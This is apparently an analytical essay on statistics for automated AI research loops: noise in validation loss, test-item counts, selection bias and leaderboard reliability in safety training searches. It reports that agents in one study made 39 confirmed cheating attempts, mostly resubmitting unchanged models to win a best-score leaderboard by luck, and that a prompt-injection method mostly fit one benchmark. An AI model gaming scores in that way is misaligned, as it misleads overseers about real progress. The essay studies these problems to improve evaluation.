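AI agents have made steady progress on this contest. One of its tracks fixes the model and the data and counts how many training steps a new optimizer needs to reach the target loss. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 runs on this track over two weeks. The better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. At one point, the agents' two leading results were based on 31 and 8 repeat runs. In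 Prime Intellect's later comparison, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, almost every listed model beat the baseline of 3,290 steps. The best, Claude Fable 5, needed 2,726, though the human record had by then fallen to 2,600.

Small differences in validation loss still need repeated runs to confirm. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) compares a new architecture with a standard one, using the same seed for both models in each pair of runs. At 191 million parameters, the differences in loss over three seeds were −0.0047, +0.0011 and −0.0064 nats, so a single pair could have shown either model ahead. If the average of −0.0033 is the true effect, confirming it would take about a dozen pairs. At 374 million parameters, the differences were −0.0227 and −0.0261, and one pair would have been enough to see which model was better.

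A loop can also change its own noise. *LoopTitan* gives an example where one model trained with AdamW beats another by 0.0019 bits per byte, with three seeds each. That gap is within two standard errors based on the noise measured for AdamW, but more than two based on the average noise of AdamW and Muon. An agent that switches optimizers during a search should therefore measure the noise again.

### The spread between models

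Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, worried that the improvements he had found while training his own language model might be noise. One of them, gradient clipping, which limits the size of each weight update, had lowered his loss by 0.014 nats, or 0.3%. Whether a gain this small is noise depends on how it compares with the variation between runs.

The ratio of spread to jitter that Heineman and colleagues used makes this comparison for any benchmark. They call the spread signal and the jitter noise, and divide each by the average score:

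signal-to-noise ratio = (largest gap between models / mean score) / (standard deviation over final checkpoints / mean score).

They use checkpoints because a single training run produces many of them. To test whether variation between checkpoints can stand in for variation between training runs, they trained ten one-billion-parameter models with different starting weights and ten with the training data in different orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between these runs (*R*² of 0.82 and 0.86). This supports using checkpoints to identify noisy benchmarks, though the two kinds of variation may differ in size.

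Heineman and colleagues tested the ratio using models trained on 25 different collections of text. Developers usually choose a collection for a large model by training small models on the candidates and hoping the ranking stays the same at the larger size. For each of the 300 possible pairs of collections, the researchers checked whether small models, with 60 to 750 million parameters, ranked the pair the same way as models with one billion parameters. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs on which they agree, so guessing would give 50%. The ratio's correlation with decision accuracy is 0.79, so the ratio accounts for about 63% of the differences in decision accuracy between benchmarks.

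They then replaced each benchmark's usual score, which records whether the model gets the answer right, with a likelihood score. This score is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. It is validation loss computed only on correct answers. The table shows how the change affects predictions of the ranking at one billion parameters from models with 150 million.

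| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, likelihood | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (advanced mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83% | 95% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
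| Average score on all 30 benchmarks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77% | 84% |

Scoring models by likelihood raised decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks, with the largest gains where small models almost always fail. Models of 150 million parameters solve so few advanced mathematics problems that ranking them by their solutions is no better than chance. But some of these models give the correct solution a higher probability than others do, and the likelihood score measures this difference.

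Decision accuracy uses the same score for the small and the large models, so the 90% for Minerva MATH shows that likelihood in small models predicts likelihood in large ones. It doesn't show that the models with the best likelihood will solve the most problems. The likelihood score was also worse for some purposes. When Heineman and colleagues used it to predict how well a 13-billion-parameter model would do on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the prediction error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

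Two of their other findings could help loops that can't switch to likelihood. Averaging a model's scores over its last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%, without extra training. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 16 subjects with the highest ratios ranked models more reliably than the full test did, so adding items can make a test less reliable if they mostly add noise.

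### Where the advantage runs out

A capabilities loop loses most of this precision when it uses accuracy instead of loss. Heineman and colleagues found that a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC Challenge varied by 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. An agent that compared the lowest score with the highest would see a gain of 1.7 points from almost no change in the model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* puts the usual error bar for a 1,000-item benchmark at ±3.4 points, before counting the larger variation from training seeds. These capability tests have much the same problem as safety tests. The precision of validation loss comes from how it scores a model, and has little to do with whether the research is about capabilities or safety.

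The same averaging that makes the loss precise can hide a change in the ability someone cares about. Suppose an ability depends on one token in every 10,000, and a training change lowers the loss on those tokens by one nat. The average loss then falls by only 0.0001 nats, far less than the noise between seeds. Similarly, a model could become much more willing to help with dangerous requests without any visible change in its loss on ordinary web text, so a general validation loss can't serve as a safety metric.

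METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns that training a model with 124 million parameters probably looks very different from what matters at more than 100 billion. Repeating an experiment at the small size would make its result more certain, but wouldn't show whether the result holds at the larger size.

An agent can make unfair comparisons even with a precise score. Prime Intellect's agents sometimes tested a new optimizer without first adjusting the learning rate, which controls how large each update is. They also stopped some runs before the learning rate had come down as planned, although the loss usually drops in that final stage. The measured losses were accurate, but they came from badly tuned or unfinished models, and Prime Intellect suspects that the agents dropped some good ideas as a result.

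Agents can misread good scores too. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined 310 speedrun experiments from logs of earlier agent runs. Only 16% of the results that agents took to be improvements had truly beaten the best result so far, yet later experiments built on 91% of these supposed improvements. Noise probably explains only part of this, since an agent can also compare its result with an old baseline instead of the current best. A simple safeguard is to rerun the winner on new seeds after the search ends, as *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) did with two seeds kept out of the search.

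### Scoring safe and unsafe responses by their probability

Safety researchers could try to borrow the method by writing one safe and one unsafe response to each prompt and measuring how much more probability the model gives to the safe one:

margin = log *p*(safe response given prompt) − log *p*(unsafe response given prompt).

A higher margin is better. The model doesn't have to write anything and no judge has to grade it, so two of the four sources of noise disappear.

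The gain in precision could be large. Suppose each prompt has only two possible responses, one safe and one unsafe, and a model gives each a probability of 50%. A training change raises the margin by 0.2 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across 200 prompts. The standard error of the average is 0.035 nats, so the improvement is nearly six standard errors. The same change lowers the unsafe rate from 50% to about 45%. If researchers measured that drop by sampling one response per prompt from each model, the standard error of the difference would be 5 points, so the improvement would be only one standard error.

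This works best when the possible answers are fixed, as in a multiple-choice test of sycophancy. In such a test, the probability that the model gives to the wrong option equals how often it would pick that option over many samples at ordinary settings. Researchers can record that probability directly, which removes the σ² term from Miller's formula without the bias that comes from setting the temperature to zero. Some of the rule-based scorers in the loop by Chen and colleagues already compare the probabilities of two candidate answers.

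It is much less clear that the method works for free-form responses, because a model can comply with a harmful request in many ways and the margin covers only one of them. For example, a model might assign 10% probability to the safe response on file, 10% to the unsafe one, and 80% to other responses, half of which are unsafe. Its true unsafe rate is 50%. After training, it assigns 5% to the safe response, 1% to the unsafe one, and 94% to the others, half of which are still unsafe. The margin has risen from 0 to 1.6 nats, which looks like a big improvement, but the unsafe rate has fallen only to 48%.

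A loop could easily run into this problem. The sycophancy proposal described earlier trains the target model to prefer a response that holds its position over one that gives in. If a loop scored such proposals by a margin between similar responses, the training would raise the score directly, even if the model's own responses didn't change. Style can cause a related error, because a model that has learned to write short, plain refusals may assign a low probability to a stored refusal that is long and apologetic, even though it refuses every time. Dividing by length would correct only part of this error.

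Models that reason before answering add another difficulty, because the probability of the answer depends on the reasoning. Researchers can sample the reasoning first, which brings back some of the response noise, or score the answer without any reasoning, which measures the model under conditions its users may never encounter. Multi-turn conversations are harder still, because each user message depends on the model's previous response.

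Heineman and colleagues' 30 benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics and code, so their results can't show whether margins track unsafe behaviour. Researchers could test this with a version of decision accuracy. They would take a few dozen models from a safety loop, sample many responses from each to estimate its unsafe rate, and count how often the margin and the unsafe rate rank a pair of models the same way. They would need to repeat the test on models that a loop had selected for their margins, because a score can track behaviour well until agents start optimising it.

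If the margin passed both tests, a loop could use it to screen many proposals and sample responses only for the best ones. The margin might also reflect changes in responses too rare to appear in a sample, although estimating how often those responses occur is a separate problem.

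## How many test items a safety comparison needs

Unless margins between stored responses prove reliable, most safety loops will have to sample responses and count how many pass. The smallest improvement a loop can detect then depends largely on the number of test items.

### The minimum detectable difference

Suppose two models each pass a share *p* of items, and each takes its own test of *n* items. Each score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so the difference between them has a standard error of √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). By the usual 5% standard, a measured difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. As in the HumanEval example earlier, a real difference of that size gives only 50% power. For 80% power, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a bell-shaped error falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its centre 20% of the time. The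 two numbers add up to 2.8, so

minimum detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

When both models take the same test, only the items on which they disagree affect the difference. If they disagree on a share *d* of the items, the standard error is about √(*d*/*n*), and

minimum detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(*d*/*n*).

Two unrelated models that each pass half the items would disagree on half of them, so the number of items needed is the same as in the first formula. Related models usually disagree less. The table shows both cases for models that pass about half the items.

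| Items | Separate tests | Same items, 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 points | 25 points |
| 100 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 200 | 14 points | 9 points |
| 500 | 9 points | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 1.3 points |

Beyer and colleagues found that common jailbreak datasets contain 100 to 500 prompts. When each model is tested on a separate set of prompts, 100 prompts per model can detect differences as small as 20 points, and 500 can detect differences as small as 9 points.

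Suppose a paired comparison tests two models on the same 200 items, and they disagree on 40. If the new model passes 29 of those 40 and the old one passes the other 11, the new model is ahead by 18 items, or 9 percentage points. If neither model were better, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.6% of the time. The 160 items on which the models agree don't affect this probability.

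The assumption of 20% disagreement is slightly optimistic. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of a paired difference was usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), which means about 25% disagreement when the models pass half the items. That raises the figure for 200 items from 9 points to 10. Wang's tests measure correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming, so the finding may not hold for safety tests.

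Even variants of one model, which are what a loop compares, can get different results on many items, because sampling makes a model's responses vary from run to run. If the model's chance of passing each item is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the test, two runs of the same model will differ on a third of the items on average.

The formula also gives the number of items needed to detect a given improvement. The deception loop described earlier gained up to 41 points. If it did so in ten equal steps, each step would be about 4 points, and detecting one would take about 1,000 shared items. Detecting a 2-point step would take about 4,000.

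### More responses to the same items

Miller extends the split between item noise and response noise to a comparison of two models:

minimum detectable difference = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ²/*K* + σ²/*K*)/*n*).

Here ω² is how much the gap between the models' average scores varies from item to item, σ² is each model's response noise, and *K* is the number of responses that each model gives per item. Miller works through a test of 198 items with evenly spread difficulty, where the models' average scores on each item have a correlation of 0.5. One response per item gives a minimum detectable difference of 12.9 points, ten responses give 6.8, and no number of responses can bring it below 5.7. (Miller's own figures are 13.2 and 7.5, because the example sets ω² to 1/9 where its assumptions give 1/12.)

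Sampling ten responses to each of 198 items takes 1,980 responses per model. Using 1,980 different items with one response each would lower the minimum detectable difference to about 4 points, so new items are a better use of compute if a team has them. But good safety items take people time to write and check, so an automated research loop may have to use more responses per item instead.

Wang's measurements suggest that combining pairing with repeated responses can help a lot. On HumanEval, the difference needed for significance fell from 11 points to 8 with either method alone, and to between 2 and 4 with both. With 80% power, the corresponding differences are 16, 11 and 3 to 6 points. The combination works well because pairing removes much of the item noise, so most of what remains is usually response noise, which repeated responses reduce.

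How much extra responses per item help depends on the sampling temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, but response noise was larger at 0.8 and item noise was larger at 0.2. Extra responses can't reduce item noise, so they would have helped less at 0.2.

### Items that come in groups

The formulas assume that items are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related items. A model that misreads a passage will tend to miss several questions about it. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points if the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 if the calculation allowed for questions sharing a passage. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent items, the test was about as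 informative as 1,000 independent questions.

Safety benchmarks often have this structure because their makers put the same harmful request into several jailbreak templates. Suppose a test has 40 requests in 5 templates each, and results for the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The 200 prompts then give about as much information as 67 independent ones, and the minimum detectable difference between separate tests rises from 14 points to 24. In a paired comparison, the effective sample size depends on whether the differences between the models are correlated within a group. They may be, since training a model to refuse one version of a request probably helps it refuse the others.

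Chen and colleagues set a minimum of 25 items. For a benchmark built from templates, they counted the underlying scenarios rather than the expanded prompts.

### Differences between training runs

The calculations so far compare two trained models. A loop usually needs to know whether one training method is better than another, and the same method can produce better or worse models depending on the seed. If τ is the standard deviation of the true score between seeds, and each method gets *m* training runs, then

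variance of the difference = variance from items and responses + 2τ²/*m*.

Suppose τ is 3 points. With one run of each method and 200 shared items, the minimum detectable difference rises from 9 points to 15. An unlimited number of items would lower it only to 12. Training each method three times and keeping the 200 items would lower it to 11 or slightly less.

A significant difference across test items can still be due to a lucky training seed. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their seed. If the seed made no difference, about 5% of the pairs should have differed significantly. The share was higher on one benchmark of factual questions and lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. A research loop that kept the higher-scoring model from such a pair on the factual benchmark might have a better model, but the result wouldn't show which method to use next.

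Measuring τ also requires training runs. Scores on individual items can't reveal it, because a change of seed can affect many items at once.

### Error bars on small tests

The factor of 2.8 assumes that errors in a score follow a bell curve. This is a good approximation for large tests, and Miller recommends it as the standard way to calculate error bars. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using it with fewer than a few hundred items. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values are roughly bell-shaped.)

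In a simulation of 80,000 tests with known true pass rates, 95% confidence intervals based on 100 items contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Part of the reason is that the usual formula estimates the error from the score itself. When a model with a high pass rate gets lucky, its score moves closer to 100% and the interval narrows when it needs to be wider.

The usual 95% interval fails most obviously when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model passes 24 of 25 items, the interval runs from 88% to 104%. If it passes all 25, the interval has no width, as if the model could never fail.

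The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true pass rate that could plausibly have produced the observed score, given the error that rate implies. For 25 passes out of 25, it runs from 87% to 100%. A simple Bayesian method, which treats every pass rate as equally likely before the test and updates on the results, gives nearly the same answer. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either method for a single model.

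Uncertainty is harder to estimate for paired comparisons and grouped items. In both cases, only Bayesian methods designed for the structure of the data gave reliable intervals on small simulated tests. The popular bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test items to estimate how much the score varies, also produced intervals that were too narrow.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also warns against using the bootstrap for tests with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15. But Arawjo found that a Bayesian method for paired pass-or-fail scores became less reliable above about 125 items, so a research loop may need different methods for its small and large tests.

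For most automated research loops, low power is a bigger problem than these faulty intervals. At 100 items, the faulty interval misses the true value 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. That error is modest compared with being unable to reliably detect a difference of less than 13 to 20 points. The faulty intervals matter more for a gate, or for a model that almost never fails.

### What the automated alignment researchers could detect

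Chen and colleagues wanted at least 25 items per benchmark so that each score would have "low enough sampling variance to separate a real gain from noise". With 25 items, only very large gains can be separated from noise. The table's figure of 40 points is rough for a sample this small. A more careful calculation gives about 36 points for a model that starts at 50%, because scores vary less as they approach 100%.

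The loops combine three to five benchmarks of about 200 items each, and the average across them is more useful than a single benchmark's score. A plain average of four such benchmarks would have a minimum detectable difference of 4 to 7 points. That is small enough to confirm most of the loops' reported gains over the untrained model, but too large to rank methods that differ by a point or two.

The capability gate is weaker. It uses 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify. A method fails if its 95% interval on any of these tests lies entirely below the untrained model's interval. Each interval extends about 6 points either way, so the measured drop must exceed 11 to 13 points for a method to fail. A method would need a real loss of roughly 14 to 17 points to fail 80% of the time.

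Two scores can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, though overlap is often taken as evidence that the difference could be chance. The intervals also don't account for both models having answered the same prompts, as a paired test does. Five of the winning methods lost 9.5 to 12 points on IFEval. In a paired test on 200 prompts, even a 9.5-point drop is significant unless the two models' results differ on nearly half the prompts, so a paired test of the existing responses would probably have flagged all five methods.

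A gate could also pass a method only if the data rule out a loss of more than 5 points. With 20% disagreement, the gate would need about 500 prompts to pass a harmless method 80% of the time. With 200 prompts, it would reject harmless methods about half the time.

### Ten small drops together

IFEval scores fell for all ten winning methods. If the methods had no effect and the results were independent, this would happen about once in 1,000 tries. Even if the five smaller drops were close to zero, the average drop across all ten would be at least 4.8 points, about three standard errors for ten independent comparisons. The gate passed all ten methods, but pooling their results reveals the decline.

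But the ten results aren't independent, because Chen and colleagues drew the 200 prompts once and used them for every method. If those prompts happen to contain many instructions that safety training disrupts, all ten drops are too large, and averaging them doesn't remove the error. The results are good evidence that the methods did worse on these prompts, but weaker evidence of the size of the loss on other instructions, including the five of IFEval's 25 types that the gate leaves out.

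The ten methods also started from only five untrained models. Three methods started from Qwen3.5-2B, so if that model's original score was too high by luck, all three would appear to make it worse. In the extreme case where scores for methods with the same starting model always rise or fall together, there are only five independent results, and the chance that all five fall is about 3%.

The gate, by contrast, removed methods with larger measured drops, so the winners' measured losses may slightly understate their real ones. A real loss of instruction following still seems the most likely explanation. Testing the ten finished models on a few hundred new prompts, with several responses each, would give a much better estimate of the size of that loss.

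### How the scoring magnifies noise

Dividing a gain by the available headroom magnifies its noise most when the untrained model already does well. If the model passes 80% of 200 items, its score has a standard error of 2.8 points, which is 14% of the remaining 20 points of headroom.

| Untrained model's score | Standard error of a score, 200 items | Standard error of headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
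| 20% | 2.8 points | 3.5 points |
| 50% | 3.5 points | 7 points |
| 80% | 2.8 points | 14 points |
| 90% | 2.1 points | 21 points |

The figures apply when the trained model still scores close to the untrained one, and they don't account for error in the untrained model's score.

Dividing by the headroom doesn't make a real gain on a single benchmark harder to detect, because it magnifies the gain and the noise equally. In separate tests of 200 items, a method that starts from 80% has to gain about 10 points, or half the headroom, for the gain to be detectable with or without the division. The division becomes a problem when a loop combines benchmarks. If one starts at 20% and another at 80%, the second contributes four times as much noise as the first, although both count equally.

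The geometric mean is also vulnerable to noise on a single benchmark, which can bring the total to zero, because it multiplies the headroom closed on *B* benchmarks and takes the *B*th root. Suppose a method truly adds 3 points on each of three benchmarks, and each has 200 items with 20% disagreement. Each benchmark has a 17% chance of showing no gain because of noise. The chance that at least one of the three shows no gain is 43%, and with five benchmarks it would be 61%. A plain average of the three would be zero or negative only 5% of the time.

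This hardly matters once a method closes most of the headroom. If the three benchmarks show 75%, 80% and 85%, the geometric mean is 79.9%, almost the same as the plain average of 80%. The zeros mainly affect small early gains, which a loop needs to build on. The zeros probably matter more for a failure like sycophancy, where the best method closed only 26% of the headroom, than for deception.

A score of zero is also little help in working out what went wrong. On three of the seven failures for which people submitted ideas, no human idea both passed the gate and scored above zero. Some of those ideas may have had no effect, while others may have helped on most benchmarks but done slightly worse on one.

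The harsh rule is reasonable because Chen and colleagues found that optimising a single benchmark did not produce a general improvement. A loop could keep most of the rule's protection by giving a zero only when a paired test shows that a benchmark has got significantly worse, and using a plain average otherwise.

### Choosing more informative items

Many test items do little to distinguish between models because almost every model passes them or almost every model fails them, so a test could be shorter without them. Item response theory, which designers of school and military tests have long used, can identify the useful items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models.

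Their model describes each item by its difficulty *b* and its discrimination *a*, which is how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. A model with ability θ passes with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

An item provides *a*²*P*(1 − *P*) of information, where *a* is its discrimination and *P* is the model's probability of passing it. Information is highest when discrimination is high and the model has an even chance of passing. The researchers used this to build fixed short tests and adaptive tests that choose each item based on the model's earlier answers. They chose the items using three quarters of the models and checked the predictions on the rest.

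Adaptive selection helped most on very short tests. On three of the benchmarks, ten adaptive items predicted the full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random items. With 25 items, the advantage shrank to between 4 and 21%. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. For a combined score over all eight, 25 adaptive items were about as good as 55 random ones, but the two methods were hard to tell apart beyond 100 items.

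Careful selection can roughly halve the number of items in a short test, but it helps little in a loop that already uses 200 items. Short tests also have limited precision. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, 25 selected items had a typical error of 5.2 points, compared with 6.5 for random items. If the errors for two models are independent, the minimum detectable difference between them with the selected items would be about 20 points.

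Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that ten items can cut the cost of some benchmarks by 97 to 99%. This claim is fair for reproducing the scores of very different models, from one billion parameters to about a trillion, but an automated research loop has to separate variants of the same model, whose scores are much closer together. The short tests' errors are also measured against the full benchmark's score, so they leave out the noise in that score. A short test that perfectly predicted a 200-item score would still have all the item noise of those 200 items.

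The choice of items is noisy too. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models in half and used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating HarmBench items, those items kept only 38% of their apparent discrimination in the other half. A statistical correction raised this to 76%. Wang argues that a few questions can't give a reliable signal when response noise is high. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected only one response per item, at temperature zero, so their results don't settle that point.

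Safety training could also change which items are informative. In a loop that trains against jailbreaks, every variant might easily pass an item that separates ordinary chat models well. A team could instead choose items that its own untrained model fails, but it would then have to score that model again with new responses, because some of the original failures were due to chance and the model would pass those items the next time without any training.

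## What happens when a loop keeps the best of many noisy scores

When a loop picks the method with the highest score, part of that score is usually luck, so the method tends to score lower when the loop tests it again. This selection bias grows with the number of methods the loop tries. Methods picked this way therefore need a second test, as do items that a team picks because its model failed them.

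### How much of the winning score is luck

Suppose a loop tries 150 methods that are all equally good, and the noise in their scores is independent and bell-shaped. On average, the highest score will be about 2.6 standard errors above the methods' shared true score. On a 200-item test where every method truly passes half the items, the standard error is 3.5 points, so the winner will appear about 9 points better than it is.

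The overstatement grows slowly with the number of methods tried. It averages 1.5 standard errors for the best of 10 methods, 2.4 for the best of 75 and 3.2 for the best of 1,000. Trying half as many methods therefore reduces it only slightly, while halving the standard error halves it.

An overstatement of 9 points makes the champion pollution described earlier severe. A new method that truly passes 55% of items is better than the winner, which truly passes 50%, but it would beat the winner's recorded 59% only about one time in nine.

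Chen and colleagues accept that their best-of-150 scores are biased upwards, and the bias can be roughly estimated. If a model starts at 50% and the loop averages four 200-item benchmarks, the standard error of the headroom closed is about 3.5 percentage points, so the best of 150 equally good methods would appear to close about 9% of the headroom by luck. That is small compared with the 82% the loop closed on deception, but a third of the 26% it closed on sycophancy. The true bias is probably smaller if the methods differ in quality, because the top score then partly reflects a better method. Variation between training seeds would make the bias larger.

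### Many rough tests or fewer careful ones

The minimum detectable difference describes a single comparison. A loop makes many comparisons and can get most of them wrong, as long as it ends up with a good method. A useful measure for a loop is therefore the winner's real gain for a given amount of testing.

Suppose the true effects of the methods follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation *g*, and each score has standard error *s*. Let *E* be the average highest value among as many random draws from a standard bell curve as there are methods. It is about 2.6 for 150 methods and 2.1 for 37. Then

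gain the winner shows = *E* × √(*g*² + *s*²),

real gain = *E* × *g*²/√(*g*² + *s*²).

If *g* = 3 points and a loop tests 150 methods on 200 items each, the winner's measured gain will be about 12 points and its true gain about 5. The same 30,000 responses could instead test 37 methods on 800 items each. The winner's measured gain would then be about 7 points and its true gain about 5.5. The second loop tests a quarter as many methods, but its winner is slightly better and the measured gain is much more accurate.

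The table gives the shown and real gains in points for three sizes of effect. Every column uses 30,000 responses.

| Standard deviation of true effects | 150 methods, 200 items | 37 methods, 800 items | 15 methods, 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9.7 shown, 0.7 real | 4.3 shown, 1.05 real | 2.6 shown, 1.2 real |
| 3 points | 12.3 shown, 5.1 real | 7.4 shown, 5.5 real | 5.6 shown, 4.9 real |
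| 10 points | 28 shown, 25 real | 22 shown, 21 real | 17.5 shown, 17 real |

When effects are small, testing each idea more precisely helps a loop more than trying extra ideas. With effects of 1 point, the wide search appears to gain almost 10 points, but nearly all of that is luck. Even a rough test can find good methods when effects are large, and trying more methods then helps. Since the easy improvements probably come first, a loop may do best to start with short tests and lengthen them as the remaining gains get smaller.

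These figures assume bell-shaped effects, independent noise, and training that takes little time compared with scoring. The last assumption is wrong for Chen and colleagues' loop, where each method trained for about 30 minutes and each benchmark had to finish in about the same time. If training a method takes as long as scoring it on 200 items, the time needed to train and score 150 methods on 200 items each would also cover 60 methods on 800 items each. The winner of those 60 would be worth about 6 points when *g* is 3, so including training time strengthens the case for longer tests.

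The methods also share some of their noise, because they are all scored on the same items. An unusually easy set of items raises all the scores together and doesn't change which method ranks first. If models disagree on 20% of 200 items, the noise that affects the ranking is only about 2.2 points. With effects of 3 points, the wide search then does slightly better, with a real gain of 6.4 points against 6.0 for the precise search. With effects of 1 point, the precise search still does better, with a gain of 1.4 points against 1.1.

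If results vary a lot between random seeds, the loop would also have to use part of its budget to repeat training runs. Modeling the effects of ideas with a bell curve understates the value of trying many ideas if most do nothing and a few work very well.

### Repeat submissions and lucky runs

Because the leaderboard keeps the highest score, an agent can gain from noise without improving its model. Of the 39 cheating attempts that Chen and colleagues confirmed, 26 were resubmissions of the same model in the hope of a higher score. On a 200-item test with evenly spread difficulty, response noise alone has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, so the best of five submissions of an unchanged model would exceed its true score on those items by about 3.4 points on average.

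An evaluator could remove the incentive to resubmit by recognising a model it has already scored and averaging that model's scores. Resubmitting would then make the leaderboard more accurate.

Luck also affects comparisons between whole searches. Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy search with parts of their system removed and compared the best scores among the first 150 methods, with each score coming from one search.

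| Version of the system | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 23.3% |
| No forum for sharing results between agents | 17.1% |
| No internet, but a literature review prepared in advance | 29.4% |
| No internet and no literature review | 20.7% |

Chen and colleagues call this ordering only suggestive, because repeating the same version of the search changed the result by more than the gaps in the table. The table is therefore weak evidence that the forum and the literature review matter and internet access doesn't. Taken literally, it would also mean that removing internet access helped about as much as removing the forum hurt, which seems unlikely. If the standard deviation between searches were 6 points, detecting a 6-point difference would take about 16 searches of each version, each lasting up to two days.

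Larger differences need fewer repeats. In another set of single sycophancy searches, Chen and colleagues restricted how the agents could train the model. When agents could only train it to imitate example responses, the best method closed 4.5% of the headroom if they could create their own examples and 6.0% if they had to use public data. Letting them also train the model to match a frozen copy of itself raised the best result to 18.7%, compared with 26.4% for the unrestricted search. The roughly 20-point gap between imitation alone and the unrestricted search is probably real. The 1.5-point gap between the two kinds of data could easily be chance, as Chen and colleagues note.

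Pass/fail limits create a less obvious selection bias. In week-long searches on two larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests measurably more often than before. Most of the rejected methods failed for this reason, including all the ones with higher safety scores than the eventual winner on the larger model. That winner passed by 0.001 on a scale from 1 to 10. When many methods are close to the limit, some pass because of a lucky measurement, so the winner probably refuses harmless requests slightly more often than its measured score suggests.

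### The top half of the leaderboard

Chen and colleagues tested how well the leaderboard predicts behaviour in Petri audits. For two failures, they ranked all methods that passed the capability gate and scored above zero. They then audited four methods from different points in each ranking, with 100 conversations per method. Lower audit scores indicate safer behaviour.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
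|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement in the audit came between the untrained model and the middle of the leaderboard. On prompt injection, the middle method's audit score was 6.2 points better than the untrained model's, and the winner's was only 0.4 points better than that. On deception, the winner did no better than the middle method, and the lowest-ranked method was significantly worse than the untrained model in the audit despite a positive benchmark score.

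Chen and colleagues offer three explanations. The benchmarks may teach only a limited amount of general good behaviour, so further gains on them have little to do with the audit. The small models, each trained for half an hour, may already be about as safe as they can get. Or the audit score may keep improving in proportion to the logarithm of the benchmark score, which would look like flattening on a linear scale. They haven't run the experiments that would test which explanation is right.

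Luck may also contribute. In the simple bell-curve model above, noise weakens the link between score and quality equally across the leaderboard, so it wouldn't flatten only the top half. But if the agents spent much of the search making small changes to good methods, the top scores would be close together and more of their order would be due to noise. The audits are also too noisy to rule out a modest advantage for the winner. With the reported margins of about 0.6 points on each deception score, the minimum detectable difference between two methods is about 1.3 points.

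Chen and colleagues also repeated two searches with a rule that agents could train only methods that a model judge rated as sufficiently novel. The results are another reason not to read much into the order of the best methods. On power seeking, the best methods with and without the rule both closed 41% of the headroom, but the one found under the rule was far safer in the audits. On sycophancy, the method found under the rule did better on the benchmarks (34% against 23%) but worse in the audits, where it was barely safer than the untrained model. These are only two pairs of searches, but they suggest that a loop should treat its leading methods as roughly tied and use a different kind of test to choose between them.

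### Gains that belong to one benchmark

A gain can also be real but fail to carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents work on reducing prompt injection and scored them on a single benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. They then retrained the winning method and tested it on other benchmarks. It closed 70.9% of the headroom on Open Prompt Injection, but it made the model slightly worse on a second benchmark (−11.9%) and hardly changed it on a third (2.0%).

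Luck can't explain this result. If the model started at 50%, closing 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score would add about 35 percentage points, while the best of 150 useless methods would appear to gain about 9 by chance. The gain also remained after retraining and rescoring. The method seems to have taught the model something that works on that benchmark without making it generally resistant to injected instructions.

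However, the method wasn't completely specific to its benchmark. It closed 69.4% of the headroom on InjecAgent, a test where the model uses tools. If the researchers had checked only InjecAgent, they would have concluded that the method generalised very well. Results from a single held-out benchmark can therefore be misleading even when it has plenty of items.

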